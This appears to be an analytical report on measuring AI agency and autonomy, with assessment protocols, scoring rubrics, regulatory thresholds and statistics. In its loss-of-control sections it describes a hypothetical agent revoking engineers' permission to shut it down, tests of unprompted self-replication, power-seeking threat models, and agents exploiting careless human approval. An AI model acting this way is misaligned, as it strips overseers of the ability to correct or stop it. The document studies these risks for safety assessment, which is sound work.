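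A system's level depends on what it does during an idle period. It gets level 1 if it only leaves something for the user to collect, such as a notification. It gets level 2 if it does scheduled work, such as preparing a digest overnight, and level 3 if it responds to an outside event and adapts the response to the context. To reach level 4, it has to pass the Idle-Gap Test.

### Removing every trigger

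An idle gap is a stretch of time without user prompts, scheduled triggers or outside events. A system passes the Idle-Gap Test if its internal state produces observable activity during such a gap. If it does nothing, its idle score can be no higher than 3, however sophisticated its work on assigned tasks is.

Presgraves supplies this criterion but not a detailed procedure. An assessor could apply it to the companion chatbot as follows:

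1. **List the triggers.** The assessor reads the scaffold and notes everything that can set the chatbot going, including calendar entries, news feeds and messages from other software.
2. **Measure normal activity.** The user stays away for two weeks while everything remains connected. Suppose the chatbot opens 28 conversations, or two a day.
3. **Remove the schedules.** If the conversations stop, the schedules were responsible for them, which suggests level 2.
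4. **Remove outside events.** If conversations continued after step 3 but stop now, the chatbot was reacting to events, which suggests level 3.
5. **Wait.** The assessor records anything the chatbot still does.
6. **Reconnect everything.** If the chatbot stays silent, the earlier silence may only mean that disconnecting the triggers broke it.

The wait in step 5 must be long enough to make silence informative. If a system starts an average of *λ* conversations a day at random, independent times, the probability that it starts none in *t* days is

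$$P(\text{none})=e^{-\lambda t}$$

If the chatbot starts two conversations a day on average, it would have about a 14% chance of starting none on a given day even if removing the triggers had no effect. The chance of it starting none for three days would be only about 0.25%. A system that usually starts something once a month would need a far longer test.

The test is flawed if taken literally. A language model returns text only when software calls it, so an agent built on one stops completely if the assessor removes everything that calls the model. Presgraves therefore has to separate the part of the software that keeps a system running from the part that tells it what to do.

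### Clocks that supply time and clocks that dictate output

Presgraves calls a clock or repeating loop a "rule" if the system's output can be predicted from the trigger, as when a program posts a quotation every hour. The clock is a "substrate" if it only supplies computing time, while the content of the activity comes from the system's internal state and can't be predicted from the triggering rule alone. For example, a program might wake every hour and express whatever its current state produces, and this activity can count toward level 4. If a system has both kinds of activity, only the part driven by its internal state earns the higher level.

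Suppose the companion chatbot's scaffold runs it at eight every morning, gives it its notes on the user, and tells it to message them if it has something worth saying. On Tuesday, the user mentions a job interview that afternoon. At eight on Wednesday, the chatbot asks how the interview went.

Nobody could have predicted that question from the clock striking eight, which favours level 4. But described more broadly, the output was a friendly morning message about something the user had said, which was quite predictable. Presgraves doesn't specify how finely to describe the output, so one rater could choose level 4 and another level 2.

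The assessor can learn more by testing separately what determines whether the chatbot acts, when it acts and what it writes about. The clock determines when it acts. To test whether its notes determine if it writes, the assessor could give it notes with nothing new on 15 mornings and notes with a fresh event on another 15. If the chatbot writes on all 30 mornings, it is in effect sending a daily message. If it writes on 2 of the first 15 and 13 of the second, the notes affect whether it writes. The assessor can then swap in another user's notes to see whether the subject changes. If it does, the assessor can record that the clock determines when the chatbot writes, while the notes determine whether it writes and what about. This is more useful than a score of 2 or 4.

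The Idle-Gap Test removes current triggers but leaves the effects of earlier ones in the system's memory, so the question about the interview could be seen as a delayed reply to Tuesday's message. That doesn't seem a good reason to deny the chatbot credit, since the user never asked for a follow-up, and a friend who asks about an interview the next day has also had a reminder. Repeating the test with an empty memory would show how much of the chatbot's activity depends on what people have told it.

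### Scores for six systems

Presgraves rated six systems in July 2026. Three are task agents: Claude Code, Manus, and Nous Research's Hermes Agent. Airi is a companion system designed to run continuously. Each overall score below is the plain average of a system's levels on the seven dimensions.

| System | Goal formation, active / idle | Overall, active | Overall, idle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Airi | 3 / 4 | 3.71 | 3.86 |
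| Hermes Agent | 3 / 2 | 2.43 | 1.86 |
| Manus | 3 / 0 | 2.43 | 0.71 |
| Claude Code | 3 / 0 | 2.29 | 0.57 |
| Siri | 2 / 0 | 1.71 | 0.29 |
| ChatGPT | 2 / 0 | 1.57 | 0.86 |

The task agents reached level 4 for environmental agency during tasks because they could edit files, run code and direct subagents by themselves. Presgraves attributes all their idle activity to schedules. Claude Code and Manus could run tasks that a user had scheduled, and Hermes had a nightly self-improvement cycle. ChatGPT's idle score came mainly from features such as overnight research, which also ran on a fixed schedule. Only Airi reached level 4 for any dimension while idle, and no system reached level 5 at all.

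There are good reasons to doubt the comparison with Airi. Presgraves built Airi, did all the scoring, and developed the scale alongside the systems it was first meant to assess. The paper discloses this and warns about the ELIZA effect, the tendency to attribute human qualities to simple programs. The evidence was also uneven, because Presgraves observed Airi for about eleven months but rated the other five systems mainly from public documents and published instructions, as they stood in May 2026. Airi's idle score for goal formation later rose from 3 to 4 because of features added in June.

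Airi's lead also depends heavily on the distinction between the two kinds of clock. Its software combines a regular timer with interruptions triggered by its internal state, and Presgraves argues that the timer only supplies computing time. A rater who disagreed would give the affected dimensions no more than level 2. If that applied to all six dimensions where Airi got level 4 while idle, its idle average would fall to about 2.1, only slightly above Hermes's. Presgraves says that Airi's scores rest on observable behaviour, but it is hard to tell from behaviour alone what a timer does inside the software. An outside assessor would need to inspect the software or vary its internal state, as in the example of the morning message.

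The low idle scores for the task agents are more believable, since these products are built to wait for work. But the scores may not apply to the language models inside the products. To learn more about a model, an assessor could run it in a sandbox with tools, an empty task list and a loop that keeps calling it, and record what it does. Running several models in the same scaffold would show which differences come from the models.

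### Tools and successor systems

An AI system can help to build its own successor. In the extreme case, which Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* calls recursive self-improvement, a system could design and develop its successor entirely by itself. Anthropic says this has not happened and is not inevitable.

In September 2026, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* presented three sets of figures on how much AI research AI performs, how well people oversee the company's agents, and how the company divides its computing power. The first set includes a prototype called the R&D Automation Index.

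The Index uses a rating scale from *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026) by Epoch AI, a research organisation that studies trends in AI. Epoch AI modelled the proposal on O\*NET, a database of the tasks involved in about 1,000 American jobs. The proposal listed more than sixty tasks in AI research, such as catching problems during a training run, and rated how far current AI automated each one.

| Level | AI's part in the work |
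|---|---|
| 0, not used | None |
| 1, marginal | Helps occasionally, for example by looking something up, without changing how people work |
| 2, assists | Speeds up or improves parts of a task while a person does most of it and reviews everything |
| 3, collaborates | Does large parts under close direction, while a person makes the decisions and combines the results |
| 4, leads | Completes most of a task from a general request, while a person supervises, corrects and approves |
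| 5, autonomous | Does the whole task with little or no human involvement |

Anthropic found that Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development work as of August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, over 90% of the work was at level 3 or above, and no measured area had reached level 5.

The 26% doesn't measure generative agency, because at level 4 a person still supplies the request. An engineer might ask Claude to find out why a training run is slow and fix it, and Claude could then do nearly everything without having come up with the project. The difference appears at level 5, where the system would also identify the problem and decide what work it required, according to Mint's description of Anthropic's version. A rise from level 3 to level 4 therefore shows that people are delegating more of each task, but not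 that the AI is choosing what to work on.

The Index could also miss goals that Claude came up with itself. If Claude built an unrequested tool while fixing the training run, the work would still count as level 4. Epoch AI acknowledges that a list based on how people do research today would miss progress that AI systems make in other ways. To assess generative agency, an assessor would have to search the work records for tools and experiments that nobody had asked for, then check whether people kept using them.

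The ratings are uncertain. Anthropic used its own models to make them from internal records, including Slack messages. A model might overestimate Claude's part if people corrected its work in a meeting that left no written record, or underestimate it if engineers had stopped mentioning routine use of Claude. Epoch AI calls its own ratings "quite subjective", even though people made them. To test the Index, outside researchers could rate a random sample of the same records without seeing the models' ratings. The sample should include records from both February and August, because a change in how staff wrote about their work could look like a change in automation.

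Anthropic plans to give independent evaluators access to its systems and data so they can monitor figures like these. An outside assessment of Anthropic's development speed has already shown the limits of such checks. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports that METR reviewed Anthropic's internal data, interviewed its staff, and concluded that the company was developing AI about twice as fast as a year earlier. Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, said METR had also concluded that AI could not yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own. But according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. McCandlish defended the redactions, saying the details could help others speed up too,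 but accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check.

Anthropic's oversight figures don't show how often its agents started something unasked. Mint reports that monitoring software analysed more than a billion of the agents' decisions in August and blocked about one in 47,000, or over 21,000 in total. But a blocked decision can be a dangerous mistake on an assigned task, and an agent can start a harmless project that no monitor would block. The logs could still supply cases for an assessor to investigate.

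### Copies

To copy itself to another computer and keep running there, a model would need its own files, a machine powerful enough to run them and a way to pay for it. The AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* shows that models have become better at simplified versions of these steps in controlled tests. Such tests are useful because a model that cannot copy itself is unlikely to spread this way, even if it tries.

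A test that instructs a model to replicate measures capability, because the goal comes from the tester. To look for generative agency, an assessor could ask a coding agent to fix an unrelated bug in a sandbox that also contains the agent's own files and a password for an empty server. In separate runs, the assessor could tell the agent to copy itself, to see whether it can. If the agent copies itself in 40 of 50 runs when asked and in none of 100 when not asked, it has the ability but has shown no tendency to use it unprompted. However, an agent that copies itself unprompted in 3% of runs would still have about a 5% chance of never doing so in 100 runs. The agent might also behave differently if someone threatened to shut it down, so the assessor should vary the situation.

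### Agency, design or error

Suppose the coding agent fixes a login bug as requested, then rewrites the company's logging code, which records what the software does. The request didn't include the rewrite, but it happens in 30 of 50 sandbox runs. The agent may have misread the request, its developers may have instructed it to tidy up nearby code, or it may have formed a goal of its own, such as making future faults easier to trace.

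The Idle-Gap Test cannot distinguish between these explanations because the rewrite happens during a task. Presgraves acknowledges that the scale has no strict test of self-direction for active periods, so level 4 ratings for those periods depend partly on judgment. An assessor can instead change one condition at a time and repeat the runs.

| Change | If it misread the request | If it was following an instruction | If it had its own goal |
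|---|---|---|---|
| Describe the bug more precisely, without forbidding other work | Rewrites should become rare | Rewrites should continue | Rewrites should continue |
| Remove the instruction to tidy up | Rewrites should continue | Rewrites should become rare | Rewrites should continue |
| Supply logging code that already makes faults easy to trace | Rewrites may continue | The result depends on the instruction | Rewrites should become rare |
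| Lock the logging file for ten minutes | The agent may try again if it thinks the rewrite is part of the job | The result depends on the instruction | The agent should try again later or find another way to make faults traceable |

No single row is conclusive. A precise description might make the agent more cautious in general, and a model may have learned in training to tidy code even without instructions to do so. The change to the logging code helps test for such a habit, because an agent that has it would probably keep rewriting, while one that rewrote code to make faults traceable would have no reason to continue. The assessor can also ask the agent why it did the rewrite, but should treat the answer as a hypothesis to test, since a language model can produce a plausible reason for almost anything.

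A system can originate a specific goal even when its developers designed it to take the initiative. The developers of a companion chatbot may build its scaffold so that it starts conversations, without choosing any particular conversation. The idea of asking about the interview still comes from the chatbot. If the developers had written "ask about recent interviews" into its instructions, the idea would have been theirs. The assessor should therefore record how much of a specific goal the developers supplied, as well as whether they intended the system to take the initiative.

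The explanation also affects what the company should do, even though an unwanted rewrite can cause the same outage whether it came from a mistake, an instruction or the agent's own goal. Engineers can correct a misreading with a clearer request and delete a bad instruction. If the rewrites continue after both changes and stop only when the logging code no longer needs improvement, forbidding that one project would leave the agent free to start others. The company would do better to require approval for any change outside the assigned task.

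## Combining the results and setting risk thresholds

Testing gives an assessor many separate findings, such as how often the coding agent rewrote code it hadn't been asked to change. A company deciding whether to install the agent usually wants a summary. The assessor can turn the findings into a level for each component, and then perhaps combine the levels into one score. Both steps discard information, and combining the levels can also change which of two systems appears to have more agency.

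### From observations to levels

Presgraves gives a system the highest level whose test the evidence satisfies, and records why it withheld the next one. An assessor could do the same with this invented rubric for generative agency.

| Level | What the system does |
|---|---|
| 0 | Adds unrequested work in fewer than 10% of runs and starts nothing between tasks |
| 1 | Adds unrequested work in at least 10% of runs but starts nothing between tasks |
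| 2 | Starts unrequested activity between tasks, of the same kind each time |
| 3 | Starts unrequested activity between tasks and chooses its content from what it has learned |
| 4 | Pursues projects of its own for weeks |

The coding agent rewrote the logging code in 30 of 50 runs but does nothing between tasks, so it gets level 1. The companion chatbot usually sent messages only when its notes contained a fresh event. If it also changed what its messages were about when the assessor swapped the notes, it gets level 3.

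An agent that made the rewrite in only 5 of 50 runs would also get level 1, but one that made it in 4 would get level 0, even though a difference of one run could easily be chance. Nothing about the agent determines where the 10% cut-off should be, so the assessor should report "30 of 50" next to the level. Readers who prefer a different cut-off can then apply it.

### How an average can reverse a ranking

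Suppose similar rubrics for the other components produce the levels below, which are all invented. The last two columns replace levels 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4 with the values 0, 1, 2, 4 and 8.

| Component | Coding agent | Companion chatbot | Coding agent, respaced | Companion chatbot, respaced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Causal | 4 | 1 | 8 | 1 |
| Epistemic | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Normative | 1 | 3 | 1 | 4 |
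| Generative | 1 | 3 | 1 | 4 |
| Average | 2.0 | 2.25 | 3.0 | 2.75 |

The companion has the higher average with the original values, and the coding agent has the higher average with the new ones, although neither system has changed. The levels are ordinal, so the rubrics establish only that level 4 is above level 3, and both sets of values are consistent with that order.

If *f(k)* is the value given to level *k*, the coding agent's total is *f*(4) + *f*(2) + 2*f*(1) and the companion's is *f*(1) + *f*(2) + 2*f*(3). After removing what they share, the coding agent comes out ahead exactly when

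$$f(4)-f(3) > f(3)-f(1)$$

The ranking therefore depends on whether the top step of the scale is larger than the two steps below it combined. An assessor might well think it is if a level 3 system can take one website offline and a level 4 system can take down a payment network. This is a judgment about how much the outcomes matter, and an assessor who calculates an average makes one implicitly.

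The choice of weights causes the same problem. If the assessor keeps the original values but counts causal agency twice, the coding agent averages 2.4 and the companion 2.0.

Even when two assessors agree on spacing and weights, an average loses most of the detail in their ratings. Four components with five levels each allow 625 profiles but only 17 averages. Eighty-five profiles average 2.0, including a system at level 2 throughout and one with levels of 4, 4, 0 and 0.

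### Siri and ChatGPT

Two systems' averages can differ because of a single rating. On the seven-dimension Autonomous Agency Scale, Siri averages 1.71 and ChatGPT 1.57 while someone is using them. Presgraves gave them the same level on every dimension except environmental agency, where Siri got level 3 and ChatGPT level 2. Divided by seven, that one-level difference accounts for the entire gap between the averages.

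Level 2 requires a system to use predefined tools when explicitly instructed, and level 3 requires it to select tools to suit the task. A rater who had seen ChatGPT search the web without being told to might give it level 3, tying it with Siri. Changing the spacing between levels could never put ChatGPT ahead, because Siri scores at least as high on every dimension.

The order reverses for idle periods, when ChatGPT averages 0.86 and Siri 0.29. Combining each product's two averages would rank Siri higher only if periods of use counted for more than 80% of the total. Presgraves keeps the two averages separate, acknowledges that nobody has a principled way to weight them, and warns that averaging assumes equal gaps between levels and equal importance for each dimension. Because of these assumptions, the scale's profiles are better evidence than its averages.

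### A score built from counts

Counting events avoids the problem of spacing. Trumpler, Furlan de Assis and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic AI Autonomy Assessment*, wanted a measure that a company could keep recalculating while AI agents manage its supply chain. They count the tasks an agent carries out and calculate what share of them the agent created for itself, which they call the Initiative Rate:

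$$IR=\frac{N_I}{N}$$

*N* is the number of tasks and *N_I* the number that the agent generated. The Consultation Rate is the share of tasks, *N_C* out of *N*, for which the agent needed information, preferences or approval from someone else:

$$CR=\frac{N_C}{N}$$

The Autonomy Score combines them, with weights that add up to 1:

$$AS=w_1\,IR+w_2\,(1-CR)$$

An agent that generates all its tasks and never consults anyone scores 1. Trumpler and colleagues let each organisation choose the weights, and suggest that heavily regulated organisations might give more weight to consultation. Organisations with different weights could therefore rank the same agents differently.

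The definition of a task matters even more. Suppose the coding agent receives one task, splits it into four subtasks, and asks for approval once. It has five tasks, four of which it created, so its Initiative Rate is 0.8 and its Consultation Rate is 0.2. With equal weights, its Autonomy Score is 0.8. If it splits the same job into 19 subtasks and still asks once, the rates become 0.95 and 0.05, and the score rises to 0.95 even though the agent has done the same work with the same supervision.

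The Initiative Rate also differs from generative agency. It counts any subtask an agent creates while breaking down an assigned goal, including expected steps, so an agent could score close to 1 without ever starting anything unrequested.

Trumpler and colleagues tested the score in the beer distribution game, a simulation in which a factory, a distributor, a wholesaler and a retailer each try to keep costs down without knowing future demand. A language model ran each company for ten simulated weeks. In 240 runs, the researchers varied one company's instructions across five levels, from letting the user make every decision to working without any user input. The scores ranged from 0.33 to 0.97 but clustered near the top, with a mean of 0.83. The researchers take this as a sign that the setup had limited sensitivity.

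A 0.1 increase in the score was associated with costs about €21 lower for the distributor and €7 higher for the retailer. The results for the factory and the wholesaler were not statistically significant. Trumpler and colleagues conclude that autonomy is separate from capability and that companies closer to the customer may need tighter human oversight.

The experiment supports the first conclusion better than the second. The simulated user approved every request so that consultation would not influence the agents' decisions. Nobody corrected a bad order, so the results cannot show how much a person's oversight would have helped.

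### Averages, products, minimums and profiles

An assessor who still wants to combine levels has several rules to choose from. The table applies them to the two invented systems.

| Rule | Coding agent | Companion chatbot | What the rule assumes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average | 2.0 | 2.25 | Steps are equal, and a high level in one component makes up for a low level in another |
| Product | 8 | 18 | Level 0 means none at all, and ratios between levels are meaningful |
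| Minimum | 1 | 1 | Levels are comparable across components, and the weakest component limits the whole |
| Plain profile | 4, 2, 1, 1 | 1, 2, 3, 3 | Levels are in order within each component |

Multiplying the levels is attractive because a system with none of some essential component scores zero. But this depends on a true zero, which an ordinal scale lacks. Suppose one system has levels of 4, 4, 4 and 0 and another has level 1 throughout. Their products are 0 and 1. If the assessor numbers the same five levels from 1 to 5 instead of 0 to 4, the products become 125 and 16, so relabelling the levels reverses the ranking.

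The minimum uses only the order of the component scores, so respacing them doesn't change how it ranks systems, as long as the same respacing applies to every component. But it ignores everything except the weakest component, which makes it a strange measure of overall agency. Dung discusses people with locked-in syndrome, who can communicate only by moving their eyes. On his account, they lack efficacy but rank high on every other dimension. Under a minimum rule, they would score no higher than a system with no agency of any kind.

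Results can also be combined with a gate, a condition that a system has to meet before anything else counts. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel use one in their efficacy levels, where a system that can only observe gets zero in every environment. A gate makes sense only when one property is worthless without another, which is true of few pairs of components.

The plain profile requires the fewest assumptions, but it often does not rank one system above another, and it does not specify what action to take. Most decisions do not require a ranking. For example, a company choosing safeguards for its coding agent needs to know what the agent might do, and knowing that a companion chatbot has more agency would not help.

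### What loss-of-control arguments require

Arguments about catastrophic risk offer one way to decide which combinations of levels matter. In a 2021 report, the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith based such an argument on AI systems with three properties:

- Advanced capability. The system outperforms the best humans at some tasks that bring significant power, such as scientific research, military strategy, engineering or persuasion.
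- Agentic planning. It makes and carries out plans in pursuit of objectives, using a model of the world.
- Strategic awareness. Its model represents, reasonably accurately, what would follow from gaining and keeping power over people and its surroundings.

Carlsmith first argues that it will become possible and affordable to build such systems. He then argues that developers will have strong incentives to build them, and that it will be much harder to build systems that would not seek power in unintended ways than to build systems that would but still look attractive to use. In the remaining steps, some systems in use seek power and cause enormous damage. Some of this power-seeking grows until humanity permanently loses control of its future, which he counts as an existential catastrophe.

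Each of these six steps is conditional on the ones before it. If each step had an 80% chance once the earlier ones had happened, the whole sequence would have a chance of about 26%. Multiplying agency levels does not give a probability of catastrophe, because levels, unlike probabilities, have no true zero or equal units.

The expectation that these systems would seek power comes from the idea of instrumental convergence, which holds that power helps with almost any goal. The philosopher Dmitri Gallow separates this idea into the claim that power would be useful for most of the goals in question and the claim that very intelligent systems would pursue it. A system could fail to pursue power even if power would serve its goal, for example because it plans only a few steps ahead.

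Dung tentatively suggests that his dimensions of agency could help explain when AI systems would seek power. Planning is the most relevant, because a system that plans has learned to value some outcomes as steps toward others, and acquiring power is one such step. Reinforcement learning systems can value outcomes this way in a minimal form, because they are trained to maximize total reward over time rather than immediate reward.

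To seek power under Dung's definitions, a system would need a goal, the ability to predict which actions serve that goal, and a long enough plan. It would not need to reflect on its reasons, so a low result for intentionality would be little reassurance.

Carlsmith's conditions correspond to several parts of an assessment.

| Condition | Where an assessor would look |
|---|---|
| Advanced capability | Capability tests, reported alongside the profile, and the reach of the system's tools |
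| Agentic planning | Whether its choices change when their effects change, and how long its plans are |
| Strategic awareness | Whether it has accurate beliefs about its permissions, its overseers and what it could gain by avoiding them |
| Seeking power in unintended ways | Unrequested subgoals, and whether it gives them up when someone with authority objects |

None of this requires a system to invent its own final goal. Suppose a company tells the coding agent to keep the website online at all costs, and the agent revokes the engineers' permission to shut it down. The agent generated only the subgoal of revoking that permission. An assessor who tested generative agency only by watching the agent between tasks would miss that subgoal.

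### Setting a threshold

Because the argument depends on several conditions holding at once, a threshold for loss of control should specify a minimum for each component. As a hypothetical example, a regulator could require special safeguards for any system with at least level 3 for causal agency, level 2 for both epistemic and normative agency, and level 1 for generative agency. The minimum for generative agency is low because an unrequested subgoal was enough in the website example.

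The coding agent scores 4, 2, 1 and 1, so it falls one level short on normative agency. The companion chatbot scores 1, 2, 3 and 3 and falls short only on causal agency. A third system scores 3, 2, 2 and 1, which just meets every minimum, so it crosses the threshold.

The third system averages 2.0, the same as the coding agent and less than the companion, so any cut-off on the average that flags it also flags the other two. The regulator's rule also uses only the order of the levels within each component, so changing the spacing between levels doesn't affect its result.

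If the companion's developers give it the coding agent's publishing tools, its profile becomes 4, 2, 3 and 3, which crosses the threshold. The same could happen without new tools if the companion could send requests to the coding agent, because the two together would have that profile. In that case, a regulator who checked each product separately would find both below the threshold.

Choosing the minimums is much harder than applying them. Nobody has data on AI systems that permanently escaped human control, so no one can estimate how the risk changes between level 1 and level 2. The coding agent is also so close to the threshold that a second rater might decide it had crossed it. A cautious regulator could treat any system within one level of the threshold as having crossed it until further tests show whether it has.

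Other dangers need different thresholds. The coding agent needs only enough access and one bad instruction to cause a serious outage, so a threshold for outages should depend on causal agency alone. A threshold for emotional dependence on a companion chatbot might be based mainly on how often the chatbot starts conversations and how it responds when the user tries to end them.

### Ceilings and insurance

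Boddy and Joseph propose four uses for measurements of agency in regulation. Developers of high-risk agents would have to test them under adversarial conditions before release, much as carmakers run crash tests. Regulators would set limits for particular sectors, insurers would base premiums partly on measured agency, and governments would forbid anyone to develop or release a system above a certain level of agency. Boddy and Joseph compare this hard ceiling to emission standards and to proposed caps on the computing power used to train AI.

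Preference rigidity, independent operation and goal persistence would each have a separate limit. An agent that controls critical infrastructure, for example, might have low preference rigidity and little independent operation but high goal persistence, to make it reliable. A research assistant could operate more independently. Separate limits are more sensible than a ceiling on total agency, which would let a developer offset a dangerous increase in one dimension with a harmless reduction in another.

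A ceiling still needs a measurement that people can enforce in a dispute. Two laboratories measuring a power station's emissions will get nearly the same answer. Boddy and Joseph's method of measuring agency from a model's internal activity has no comparable record of agreement. A developer whose product is just over the limit would also have a strong incentive to train the model until the measurement falls, whether or not the model's behaviour changes.

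Insurance requires a different kind of number. Suppose the coding agent has a 1% chance each year of causing an outage that costs €2 million. The expected loss is

$$0.01\times €2{,}000{,}000=€20{,}000$$

If an approval rule cuts the chance to 0.2%, the expected loss falls to €4,000, and the insurer can offer a lower premium. Boddy and Joseph hope for this effect and point to car insurers, who pushed for airbags. But an insurer cannot calculate either figure from a rating such as "causal agency, level 4". It would need records of how often similar agents cause losses and how large those losses are. The profile could help it decide which agents are similar.

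Premiums could work well for outages and data leaks, which happen often enough to produce such records. They are much less suitable for a catastrophe that has never happened and would destroy the insurer along with everyone else. Boddy and Joseph reserve hard ceilings for risks of that size, but those are also the risks with the least evidence for setting a ceiling.

### Autonomy certificates

*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* proposes a more modest tool, an autonomy certificate. It would state the highest level of autonomy at which an agent may operate, given its model, prompts, tools and environment, using the paper's five levels based on user involvement. An outside body would issue it, perhaps a government institute, a nonprofit such as METR, or a company.

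To get a certificate, the developer would submit a working copy of the agent and an "autonomy case", an argument with evidence that the agent behaves at a stated level and no higher. The outside body would run its own private tests and either issue the certificate or ask for changes. The developer would need to renew the certificate after changing the agent's specifications or environment, for example by giving a coding agent certified to edit files a tool for altering databases. Small changes might go through a faster review.

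Certificates could also help people combine agents from different companies. Feng and colleagues point out that a group of only level 1 agents would wait for someone to assign work, while a group of only level 5 agents might communicate so little that people would struggle to steer or audit it.

The words "no higher" are the difficult part of the certificate. Suppose an agent certified at level 4 must ask for approval before every consequential action. To be 95% confident that it skips this step in fewer than 1% of cases, an evaluator would have to observe about 300 independent cases without a single failure, since

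$$0.99^{299}\approx 0.05$$

The certificate would then cover only cases like the ones in the test. It would guarantee that the agent asks for approval, but not that anyone considers the request. Feng and colleagues raise the possibility that users will stop paying attention and approve everything, and that a misaligned agent could exploit this to get riskier actions approved.

A certificate alone is not enough to judge the risk of loss of control, because it doesn't cover how much damage an agent could do or whether the agent would accept correction. Two agents with the same certificate could therefore be on opposite sides of the regulator's threshold. A certificate would be more useful if it included the whole agency profile and the permissions the agent had during the tests.

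### Matching oversight to the profile

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel do without a composite score and use each part of a profile for a different decision.

| Part of the profile | What it helps decide | Low result | High result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | How closely to supervise | Periodic review | Continuous monitoring, with a way to override the system |
| Efficacy | How strong the safety measures should be | Basic controls for a system confined to a simulation | Impact assessments and comprehensive safety measures |
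| Goal complexity | How to check that the system does what people want | Comparing its output with examples made by people | Several layers of evaluation and study of its internal reasoning |
| Generality | How widely the rules should apply | Rules for one sector | Rules that cover several sectors |

The agency profile is meant to supplement two kinds of existing rules. Risk-based rules, such as the European Union's AI Act, set requirements according to how dangerous a system is expected to be, while sector rules address problems specific to roads, classrooms or customer service. The profile can show why two systems in the same risk category need different safeguards.

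An assessor can likewise use the level for each of the four components of agency to choose safeguards. The coding agent's level 4 for causal agency is a reason to enforce approvals and keep backups. The companion's level 3 for normative agency is a reason to test whether its developers can still correct it. A company that knew only the two products' average levels, 2.0 and 2.25, might give both the same safeguards.

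Treating each result separately can miss dangerous combinations, and Kasirzadeh and Gabriel depart from that approach for the most important one. They consider full autonomy undesirable unless the system's effects are wholly contained, its capabilities are significantly limited, and it is robustly aligned, meaning that it reliably pursues what people intend. The acceptable level of autonomy therefore depends on the rest of the profile. For example, a research program might be allowed to run unsupervised in a sandbox but not with internet access.

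They also stress that profiles change. Developers can give an existing model memory, for example, which lets it pursue a goal across many sessions. Any safeguards a company chose for the old profile would then be out of date, even though the underlying model is the same.

### How AI developers treat autonomy

AI companies' safety frameworks use thresholds too, but mostly for dangerous capabilities. Presgraves describes the 2025 revision of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, under which OpenAI tracks biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement against defined risk thresholds. OpenAI also studies long-range autonomy and autonomous replication, but as research categories that do not have the same status.

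Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy originally sorted models into AI Safety Levels, and "low-level autonomous capabilities" were one of the signs of the third level. Presgraves notes that Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026 and removed its series of rising levels. Older accounts, including the one in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, are therefore out of date on this point.

Feng and colleagues criticised the versions of Anthropic's and Google DeepMind's frameworks that were current in early 2025. Those versions assessed whether a model could complete certain multi-step tasks, such as AI research, by itself. Feng and colleagues wanted evaluators to also record how much help the model needed.

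Presgraves's broader complaint is that Anthropic's and OpenAI's frameworks address autonomy only at the point where it becomes dangerous and don't grade self-directed behaviour below that point. If the coding agent began to take on small projects of its own, it could move from level 1 to level 3 for generative agency without coming near any threshold for cyberattacks or weapons.

The companies have good reason to concentrate on capability. A model that cannot carry out an attack will not do so whatever its tendencies, and a tester can usually find out what a model can do by asking it to try. Tendencies are harder to establish, since a model may behave differently when nobody is testing it. But once a model is capable of serious harm, a capability threshold is of little further use in deciding how much freedom to give it. For that decision, the company needs evidence about what the model does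 unasked and whether it accepts correction.

### Catastrophe without agency in the AI

Some people who accept that AI could cause a catastrophe doubt that it would need any agency to do so. A human could supply the planning and strategic awareness, and the AI would only need the capability. An intelligence service might direct a very capable system to break into foreign networks and manipulate public opinion, while its staff decide when to act and when to hide. The Stuxnet attack worked roughly like this on a small scale, with people gathering the intelligence and doing the planning, and malicious software sabotaging Iranian nuclear centrifuges.

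If this is right, a threshold based on agency could miss the earliest danger, because systems may become capable enough to be misused before they can plan and act strategically for themselves.

A defender of Carlsmith's argument can reply that the three properties are still present in the system made up of the AI and the people directing it, and that an assessor who evaluates both together will find them. Most companies and governments already have long-term objectives and an understanding of power, so adding a sufficiently capable AI could give them all three properties.

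The reply saves the argument, but the objection still matters for prevention. Police, export controls and limits on access can stop people from misusing an AI system, whereas a system with dangerous goals of its own requires better training and containment. The two dangers may also grow at different rates, since a person can direct only a limited number of systems at once.

Less agency can also make a system more dangerous by making it easier to misuse. The coding agent, at level 1 for normative agency, does more or less what anyone tells it, so it is easy to correct but equally easy to misuse. A system that refuses to help with an attack, and keeps refusing under pressure, has more normative agency. A regulator who capped normative agency at a low level to prevent loss of control could therefore forbid the refusals that protect against misuse. A threshold for misuse should instead depend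 on what the system can do when instructed and on who can instruct it.

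## Checking whether the numbers are reliable

A small disagreement between two assessors can change which safeguards a system gets. *Intentionality is a Design Decision* (Chiappetta and Mahari, 2026) proposes scoring AI systems from 0 to 4 on purpose, foresight, volition, temporal commitment and coherence, then averaging the five scores. An average of at least 3.0 puts a system in the second-highest of five levels, which calls for stronger oversight. The paper's example, an imaginary system that drafts contracts for a lawyer, averages about 3.0. If another assessor gave it one point less for foresight, the average would fall to about 2.8 and the system would drop a level. Chiappetta and Mahari acknowledge that nobody has yet tested whether human assessors would agree.

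An assessor can check the numbers in five steps. The assessor first has someone else rate the same evidence, then repeats the tests, changes the prompt and scaffold, tries other reasonable scoring rules, and finally checks validity. Validity comes last because a result that changes with the rater or the day cannot be a good measure of autonomy.

### Agreement between raters

The share of cases on which two raters agree can be misleading, because they would agree on some by luck. Suppose two assessors each decide whether 100 systems reach level 2 for normative agency, and they agree on 70. If each answers yes half the time, they would agree by chance on

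$$0.5\times0.5+0.5\times0.5=0.5$$

or half the systems. Cohen's kappa corrects for this. If *p_o* is the observed agreement and *p_e* the agreement expected by chance, then

$$\kappa=\frac{p_o-p_e}{1-p_e}=\frac{0.7-0.5}{1-0.5}=0.4$$

The assessors agreed 20 percentage points more often than expected by chance, which is 40% of the maximum possible improvement of 50 points. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

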